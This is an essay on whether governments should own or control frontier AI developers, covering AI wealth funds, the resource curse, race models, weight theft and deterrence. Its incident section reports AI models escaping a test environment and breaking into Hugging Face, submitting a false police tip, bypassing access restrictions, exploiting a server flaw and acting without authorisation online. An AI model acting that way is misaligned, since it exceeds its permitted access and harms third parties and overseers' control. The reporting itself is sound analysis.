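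By early December 2026 the administration had not announced a stake in any leading AI developer, but children are to receive some shares as a gift. In October Elon Musk announced a donation of shares in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, worth roughly $10.8 billion, or about 1% of his holding (Goswami, 2026, *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*). On 25 November SpaceX promised one share to every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to match it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). These shares are in addition to a $1,000 government deposit for children born from 2025 to 2028. The gifts spread some ownership without giving officials any more control over SpaceX, but the donors chose the amount and need not give again.

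### When the state profits from the companies

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but object to his method. Like Kalash, they fear that a government would be lenient with companies it profits from. They add that it would have a reason to suppress those companies' competitors and encourage people to use AI even where it does harm. For example, if Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips as much as any private investor does. They conclude that public ownership could give companies more influence over the government, the opposite of what the senator wants.

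Their example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that this ownership has not made the companies greener, while the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The example supports the point about dependence better than the one about share ownership, because Norway's fund invests only abroad and usually holds a few percent of any company. The country's oil income comes mainly from a 78% tax on petroleum profits, the state's own interests in oil fields, and its 67% stake in the oil company Equinor, which it holds outside the fund.

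The first proposed alternative to public ownership is taxation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use, and others have proposed taxing AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But a government that relied on such a tax would also want more data centres and more tokens. Taxes still have an advantage over shares, because they apply to whichever company succeeds. A fund that owned half of OpenAI would lose money if a newcomer with a better model took OpenAI's customers, while a government that taxed both companies at the same rate would have no financial reason to prefer either.

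Schneier and Nathan Sanders' other alternative is a public option like Ezra Klein's, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public researchers on a public supercomputer, is an early version. Schneier and Sanders say it is far more transparent than the leading American models and respects copyright, but doesn't seriously compete with them on performance. It therefore puts little pressure on the American models' prices for difficult work. Closing the gap would take a lot of public money, and taxpayers would have to keep paying as private models improved.

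Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in August. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into public agencies if investors decide that they will never be profitable enough. The plan would split each company in two. National laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the computers, much as they supply water or electricity. Employees would get civil-service pay, and the agencies would have no shareholders.

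This is compatible with their June objection to a government that profits from AI companies, since the new agencies would not aim for profit. People would gain as users, through open models without advertising, and no one would get a dividend. But the plan applies only if the companies fail. It offers nothing in the situation that worries Senator Sanders, in which the companies succeed and their profits replace a large part of the nation's wages.

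### The resource curse

A more serious objection to living on AI income comes from the study of oil states. Many countries with large oil revenues have unresponsive or authoritarian governments, a pattern known as the political resource curse. The usual explanation begins with how a government pays its soldiers, officials and supporters:

1. Without oil, it has to tax what people earn. It therefore wants them to earn more, which gives it a reason to build schools and roads and to keep the courts honest.
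2. People can resist taxes by hiding income, leaving the country or striking. To get their cooperation, rulers may have to offer them a say in how the money is spent.
3. Oil brings in large sums from a few sites and a small workforce. The government can cut taxes, and people who pay little have less reason to demand a say.
4. It can also buy loyalty with benefits and jobs, and pay for a stronger police force to deal with anyone who still objects.
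5. Losing office now means losing control of the oil money, so rulers fight harder to stay.

AI could weaken the incentive in the first step more than oil does. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, and that eventually raises people's earnings by $4 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets $1.2 billion back, so the schools pay for themselves even if it cares only about revenue. Finding oil changes this calculation only if the government cuts taxes. At a rate of 5%, the schools would bring in only $200 million. But if AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, the same schooling might raise earnings by just $1 billion, and even a 30% tax would return only $300 million.

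Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards, until neither companies nor governments depend on ordinary people's labour. Powerful people would then have much less reason to invest in everyone else. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and want it spread widely so that people keep some economic power. They also want better technical defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of one could lead to central control of AI, which would make the curse worse.

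Nobody knows how well elections would protect people if almost everyone depended on the state as pensioners do. Democracies already look after many people who neither work nor pay much tax, and pensioners do well in rich countries because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, who can strike and whose taxes the government needs.

### Does oil really do this?

The political scientist Michael Ross started the modern debate with his 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending contributed to it, and that oil states spend more on repression.

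Such comparisons can mislead, because oil states may have been different before anyone found oil. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were not democracies before oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became slightly more democratic. Thad Dunning's 2008 book *Crude Democracy* gives one possible reason. In very unequal countries, oil money can pay for public services without high taxes on the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup.

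Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil's harmful effect on democracy appeared only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or demanded much better terms, and the money went to the rulers. On this account, oil harms democracy mainly when the state receives the income.

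That finding is the best evidence that government ownership of AI could be politically dangerous, but it is a correlation, and much else changed in the 1970s besides who owned the oil. It also applies mostly to dictatorships that failed to become democracies. There is less evidence that oil destroys established democracies, which is reassuring for the United States. Private ownership would not necessarily avoid the problem. If AI companies earned most of the national income, the government would depend on a handful of them for taxes, and their owners would not need ordinary workers either. The special danger of public ownership is that the people who control the police and the army would also receive the money directly.

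### Why Norway escaped

Norway found its first major oil field in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service. The Norwegian economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that natural resources slowed economic growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, so their government still needed them. The state saved most of its oil income in a fund now worth around $2 trillion, and a rule agreed by the main parties normally limits spending from the fund to its expected return, currently estimated at 3% a year.

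The United States would start with the first of these advantages, an old democracy, though its parties trust each other much less than Norway's did. It might lose the second because AI could eliminate many jobs, whereas oil left almost every Norwegian job in place.

The fund in Senator Sanders's bill would also work differently from Norway's. Norway turns oil income into small stakes in thousands of foreign companies so that its savings do not depend on oil. The Sanders fund would hold only AI companies at first, and its commissioners would have to vote on how to run them. Norway's politicians can let managers invest for the long term partly because the fund does not run the Norwegian economy. A fund that could decide which AI models Americans use would face much more political pressure. Gradually selling its shares and buying a broad mix of investments would make the fund safer but give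 up the control that the senator wants.

### What Alaskans receive

Alaska is the main example of a government that pays resource income directly to residents. Since 1976, its constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the state has paid almost every resident an equal annual dividend since 1982. The first dividend was $1,000. It rose to $3,284 in 2022, including a supplement for energy costs, but was $1,000 again in 2025, which bought less than a third as much as in 1982.

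Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that Alaska's annual dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people out of poverty each year, in a state of about 740,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was one or two thousand dollars in most years, so both studies are weak evidence of how people would live on a dividend that had to replace their wages.

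Alaska's experience also suggests that such a payment can last, but that its size is not secure. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete with other spending in the annual budget. Legislators now argue each year about how to divide the fund's earnings between dividends and services such as schools. Even so, the dividend has survived for more than forty years, probably because nearly every voter receives it. Alaskans can still vote out a governor who cuts it, and most of them do not depend on it to live.

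### People outside the owning country

Senator Sanders's dividend would go to everyone in America, and Trump Accounts are for American children. But AI companies sell their products all over the world, and could put people out of work in countries that own no part of them. A plan that looks fair within the United States could therefore give nothing to most of the people who need the money most. If the $350 billion annual payout from the Sanders fund went to everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43 a year. That would matter little to most Americans, but it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, by about 4%.

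Other governments could tax AI sales in their own countries, but they would have little claim on profits earned elsewhere. A country that depends on exporting call-centre or software services could lose both that income and the taxes on it, and its government would have no AI revenue to replace them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested letting people everywhere invest in the companies, but people without savings could buy very little.

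Most foreigners would therefore gain mainly as users, so losing access would hurt them badly if the country that owned the AI restricted it, as the United States did briefly in June 2026. Open models give them some protection. Schneier and Sanders point out that open-source and Chinese developers already give away models only a few months behind the best American ones, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories. A clinic in Kenya can download an open model and keep using it whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide, though it still has to pay for the computers and would not share in the profits.

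## Would government control make accidents and misuse less likely?

The open models that keep a clinic in Kenya running are just as available to criminals who want to break into the clinic's computers. As models become more powerful, people can misuse them to do more damage, for example by writing malware or designing a pathogen. Models can also cause accidents, the worst of which would be a serious loss of control.

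Government control might make accidents and misuse less likely. If it left fewer developers, there would be fewer chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake, and those that remained would have less reason to hurry. A state can protect model weights with intelligence services and armed guards, which companies lack. It also has no investors waiting for a profit, so it can take more time. The size of these benefits would depend largely on other countries, because a government can merge or slow down only its own developers.

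### The argument for a government project

The best-known early argument is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it was a good idea. The government's relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

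Aschenbrenner's safety argument starts with the theft of model weights. He thinks a private company probably could not withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal them, because stopping it would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and heavily guarded data centres. Whoever stole a model could ignore all the precautions its developer had taken, so those precautions would achieve little.

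The other part of the argument is that a single project would have more time for safety tests. Suppose tests on a new model give ambiguous results that three more months of work would resolve. A company that waits may lose to a competitor. A single project with a six-month lead over China could use three of those months to finish the tests. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could handle such decisions when the situation changes every week.

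Aschenbrenner admits that a government project might not be competent either, but he expects startups to do worse. When the US government first looked into an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he also forecast that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and notes that he invests in AI. Those 24 months ended in June 2026, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. It is hard to tell whether he was right, because they could have got this close through theft, published research or their own work.

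Another version of the argument is less about beating China than about limiting how many groups ever have a dangerous system. Suppose that each group has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through recklessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 33% with 20 groups and about 6% with three.

States have limited the spread of a dangerous technology before. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, though hostile to each other, both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The United States and China might cooperate in the same way over AGI, and offer everyone else a share of the benefits. But making bomb material takes a large industrial plant, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy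 them. As long as Chinese companies publish open models that are nearly as good as the best, merging the American developers would hardly change the number of groups with a dangerous system.

### How a race makes developers less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

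A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because it might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

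*s = µ/(en)*,

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The risk is higher if the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to move fast enough to discourage the runner-up from cutting safety to overtake it. If the gap between their capabilities is *∆*, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most *∆*/*e*. With two teams the average gap is one third, so the average risk is 67%. With five teams the average gap falls to one sixth, and the average risk rises to 83%.

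This table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1 to two levels of enmity.

| Enmity between teams | What they know about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*e* = 1) | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| Full (*e* = 1) | Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Half (*e* = 0.5) | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Half (*e* = 0.5) | Everything | 42% | 67% |

Having fewer teams lowers the risk in every row, which supports merging companies. But a merger could increase enmity. Five companies that know each other's capabilities and are only half hostile have a 67% risk of disaster. If two fully hostile national projects replace them, the risk is still 67%, because the higher enmity cancels out the benefit of having fewer teams.

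A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety, so its risk in the model would be zero. This follows from the assumption that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. In reality, a patient monopoly could still cause a disaster if its researchers did not know how to control the AI. More teams usually mean more danger in the model, but extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

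### The race with China

A US project would end the race between American companies but not the one with China. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether that race would become more or less intense. A single project could pool all the companies' chips and move faster. That might make the project safer, because a country with a longer lead can pause when its systems become dangerous without falling behind.

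But China might pool its own resources in response, perhaps more efficiently. The American project might also slow down because of bureaucracy, the loss of competing ideas, or Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to justify a pause when one was most needed.

Hadshar and Davidson also think the race between American companies is less of a problem than it looks, since regulation could restrain it and teams inside a single project might still compete. Their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They could be wrong about the race if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if American regulation is too weak to slow the companies down.

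In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the race between two countries. Each chooses to develop AGI carefully or to hurry. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance is *x*, which is less than one half. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the greater danger.

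In this made-up example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter. A country can then expect the following.

| Its own choice | If the other country is careful | If the other country hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Hurry | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, hurrying is better whatever the other country does, because it brings 70 instead of 60 against a careful rival and 50 instead of 30 against a hasty one. Both countries therefore hurry and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises whenever

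*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*,

which in this example means whenever *c* is below 20.

If *c* is 30, hurrying against a careful rival brings only 50, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But a country that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry, since that brings 30 instead of 10. Even when both governments fear a disaster enough to prefer caution, each needs a way to check what the other is doing.

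In practice, governments can change their policy many times before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues therefore added a version with repeated rounds, in which the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round is *p*. Both countries can remain careful if

*C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)*,

where *C* is what each earns per round from ordinary AI while both are careful, and *F* is what a country would earn by hurrying alone. In the example with *c* = 10, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round than haste. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 10 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Countries can also threaten to hurry for good if the other breaks an agreement, but this works only if they can detect cheating.

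The model assumes that the two countries are identical, including in their beliefs about the dangers, and that AGI will certainly arrive. It also assumes that each government decides how fast its developers go, which is the power that government control would provide. Without this power, the US government could not promise China that American companies would slow down. Control could therefore make an agreement possible, and the power to withhold licences might be enough. A secret national project would also give the government this power, but outsiders would find the project harder to check, and officials who had staked their careers on winning would probably value being first very highly.

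### Protecting model weights

Most of the evidence that AI companies protect their weights badly comes from people who have worked at those companies. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former government hackers and members of special forces. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most companies had improved their security somewhat since then, but not enough to keep out China.

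This is largely anonymous testimony, which outsiders cannot verify. Still, one former OpenAI researcher gave a believable explanation for weak security. He guessed that the company's leaders expected little punishment if a theft occurred, whereas strict security would slow them down and might make them lose the race. A company in that position has a good reason not to tighten security alone. A security rule for every company would remove most of the problem, at least within one country.

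A national project would inherit many of the companies' weaknesses. According to Harris and Harris, it would depend on Chinese parts for its data centres and on chips made in Taiwan, and replacing these suppliers would take years. It would also need many of the researchers who now work for the companies.

Governments have lost important secrets before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The US National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used one of these tools to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. These examples don't show that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because a spy agency faces far more determined thieves, but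 a national AI project would face those thieves too.

Hadshar and Davidson think that model weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies do now. They conclude that centralizing would do more to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would want the weights even more. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. That would give much of the same protection without a merger, as long as officials enforced any requirements.

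Dangerous models can also reach the wrong people through ordinary sales. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said Anthropic had given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any threat from the government. Intelligence agencies may know things about foreign customers that a company does not, so official checks could help.

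### Whether competition can improve safety

Competition can also give companies reasons to be safer. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies may examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. Merging the companies would end this kind of competition as well as the harmful kind.

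In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs, including one with a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

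OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the fourth incident came to light only because of an outside evaluator's request. A state monopoly would have had no rival to learn from, though it could still have invited an outside evaluator. But Anthropic had missed the January incident for about seven months, and no law had required either company to look. Officials with the power to demand such searches might have ordered one earlier.

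Companies have also tried to slow down together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, delaying others and pausing some training, and that the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing". Neither company was stopping altogether. In the race model, a company gains by being slightly less careful than the others, so a voluntary promise to slow down is likely to weaken when a rival gets close, whereas a government could make the promise binding.

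Government testers can have the same accidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Many state programmes with dangerous technology have not published such reports.

### What safety records can show

On 2 April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Officials vaccinated tens of thousands of residents but blamed contaminated meat, and the security police seized hospital records. The Soviet government never admitted the cause. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of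 the laboratory.

Soviet officials had a particular reason to lie, because the truth would have revealed that the laboratory belonged to a biological weapons programme banned by a treaty the Soviet Union had joined. A government running a secret AI project in breach of an international agreement would have a similar reason to hide an accident, even if other countries needed to know about it to protect themselves.

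The US Navy, by contrast, has operated nuclear reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, by its own account, since its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. If accidents happened at random at a rate above about one in 2,300 reactor-years, such a record would be unlikely. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, with 228 people aboard, but does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. Private companies such as Westinghouse built the reactors, while a single Navy office supervised their design, crew training and daily operation. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran that office for more than 30 years.

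The Soviet navy also ran state-owned reactors in secret, but several had fatal accidents. A reactor on the submarine *K-19* lost its cooling in 1961, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine killed ten people. State ownership and secrecy therefore cannot explain the American record. Strict training and clear responsibility are more likely reasons, and private industry can copy both. After the 1979 accident at the privately run Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and chose the first captain of the *Nautilus* to lead it.

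AI companies have much shorter records. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. It had been marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for the delay.

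Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact. It told the affected agencies and the White House, but withheld the names of the organizations and some details.

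The difference between delays of 81 days and 13 years doesn't show that companies are more open than governments, because the two cases are too different. Anthropic had to admit to a false tip that harmed nobody, whereas Soviet officials were hiding dozens of deaths. A company responsible for that many deaths might also have tried to hide them, but it would have found this harder because it could not have seized hospital records or stopped journalists from asking questions. A government project in a country with independent courts and a free press would face some of the same obstacles, unless officials could keep the matter classified.

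The naval record is also hard to apply to AI. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail, and the Navy used the same designs for many years. Anthropic's first search found an incident in about one of every 47,000 test runs, and at that rate a company would have dozens of incidents over millions of runs. AI developers also replace their best models every few months, so even a long period without accidents is weak evidence of how the next model will behave, whether a company or a government controls it.

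## Why might a state-run project lead to war?

A government project could lead to war even without an accident, if another country attacked to stop it from succeeding. That country would have reason to attack, even if it did not expect an invasion, if it believed that a rival with superintelligence could soon dictate terms to it and that its own chances in a fight would never be better than now.

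### Why a rising state's promises are worth little

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is almost always a deal that would leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. To avoid a war now, it promises to be generous later. But no court or police force can enforce that promise, and once the state is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. The other state can foresee this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

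This can happen even if neither state is greedy and both agree exactly about who is stronger today and who will be stronger tomorrow. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. One of his examples is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to put pressure on American leaders.

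German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because everyone knew Russia would push harder once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to take risks while governments on both sides were hiding how far they would go, but he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

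### How large the shift has to be

In a made-up example, two states want the same thing, such as territory or trade, and divide one unit of it today and another tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both units, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.2 units in the war. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 units to it.

To keep the peace, the rising state can give up all of today's unit. Tomorrow it will set the terms, and it will offer only what the other state could get by fighting then, in a war over one unit with the same losses as a war today.

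| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | What it can get tomorrow | Most it can get from peace | Value of fighting today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, because fighting would be worth −0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | A bargain exists |

The war in the first case is wasteful because it leaves the two states with an expected 1.6 units between them instead of 2. Both would do better if the declining state received all of today's unit and 0.4 of tomorrow's. The declining state would then have 1.4 units instead of 1.2, and the rising state would have 0.6 instead of 0.4. But the rising state would not hand over the 0.4 of tomorrow's unit, because by then its opponent could no longer gain anything by fighting. The declining state attacks today if its chance of winning a war tomorrow would be below 0.4.

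The result also depends on who sets tomorrow's terms. If the declining state could somehow bargain so well that the rising state received only what war would bring it, which is 0.7 in the first case, then peace would be worth up to 1.3 and the declining state would not have to attack. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes this more generous assumption and still finds that war can follow if power shifts far enough and fast enough. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one prefers to fight when

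*Δ(1 − d) > d*,

where *Δ* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because *Δ* cannot be greater than 1.

A nuclear war between the United States and China could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, so by this formula neither should start one, however fast the other is rising. But a country that thinks it can wreck a few data centres without starting a larger war will estimate a much lower *d*, and a much smaller shift in power will then seem worth preventing. The speed of the shift also matters, because states can adjust their bargains gradually when power shifts slowly, but a sudden leap in AI might give them no chance to do so.

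Advanced AI also makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains. Governments often make their promises credible by arranging to suffer if they break them, for instance by publicly staking their reputation. But a bad reputation would do little harm to a state that could overpower all the others. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had that power, and then break it. Even a peaceful government might lose office in the meantime, or its leaders might change their minds once they could get whatever they wanted. Patell and Guest do not think the problem is hopeless. A rival may doubt that AI can provide so much power, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments, and modest reassurance might then be enough.

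### A race that defeats itself

Many people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence believe the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume that governments are rational and know what is at stake, since otherwise there would be no race to win. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should oppose the race.

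A nuclear power has a decisive advantage over another only if it can prevent nuclear retaliation. China and Russia would therefore have to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and act before it was finished. They might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

Rivals might not attack a US project if they had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race. It could try to hide how close it was to success, but this would be hard because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win. The race would then be very close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for caution. The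 United States gains little by going first if China can steal the project's research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

Even a country that avoided war would face two more dangers. If an AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces escaped control, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. The AI would probably provide a decisive lead only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to respond, which is also when researchers would find it hardest to control. If researchers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters as over China, and could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

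Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

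The conclusion depends on those payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who were confident that they could control a superintelligence and that no one would dare attack them might well see the race that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe leaders who go ahead despite the danger. They see a 10% chance of losing control of the system if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and consider both outcomes equally bad.

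The argument also does not apply to a government that wants a moderate lead in useful AI and does not expect to disarm anyone. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, states have less to gain by racing and less reason to attack. But a rival whose generals do not share his doubts might still do either.

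### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They expect powerful countries to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival lasting dominance. If every government knows this, they argue, none will openly try to gain such dominance, just as the fear of retaliation has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

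The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and end with missile strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such attacks would be fairly easy today. Leading developers depend on billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground, and most of them have weak security. The chips also come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

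Deterrence by sabotage works by stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than by retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because the threat remains even if nobody can prove who carried out the last attack. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to say which activities would alarm them, respond in small steps, and let each other check their projects.

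Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, that China is willing to attack American AI development to prevent this, and that the United States would back down rather than retaliate. War is most likely if the first two claims are true and the third is false. In that case, China would discover only after attacking that the United States would not back down.

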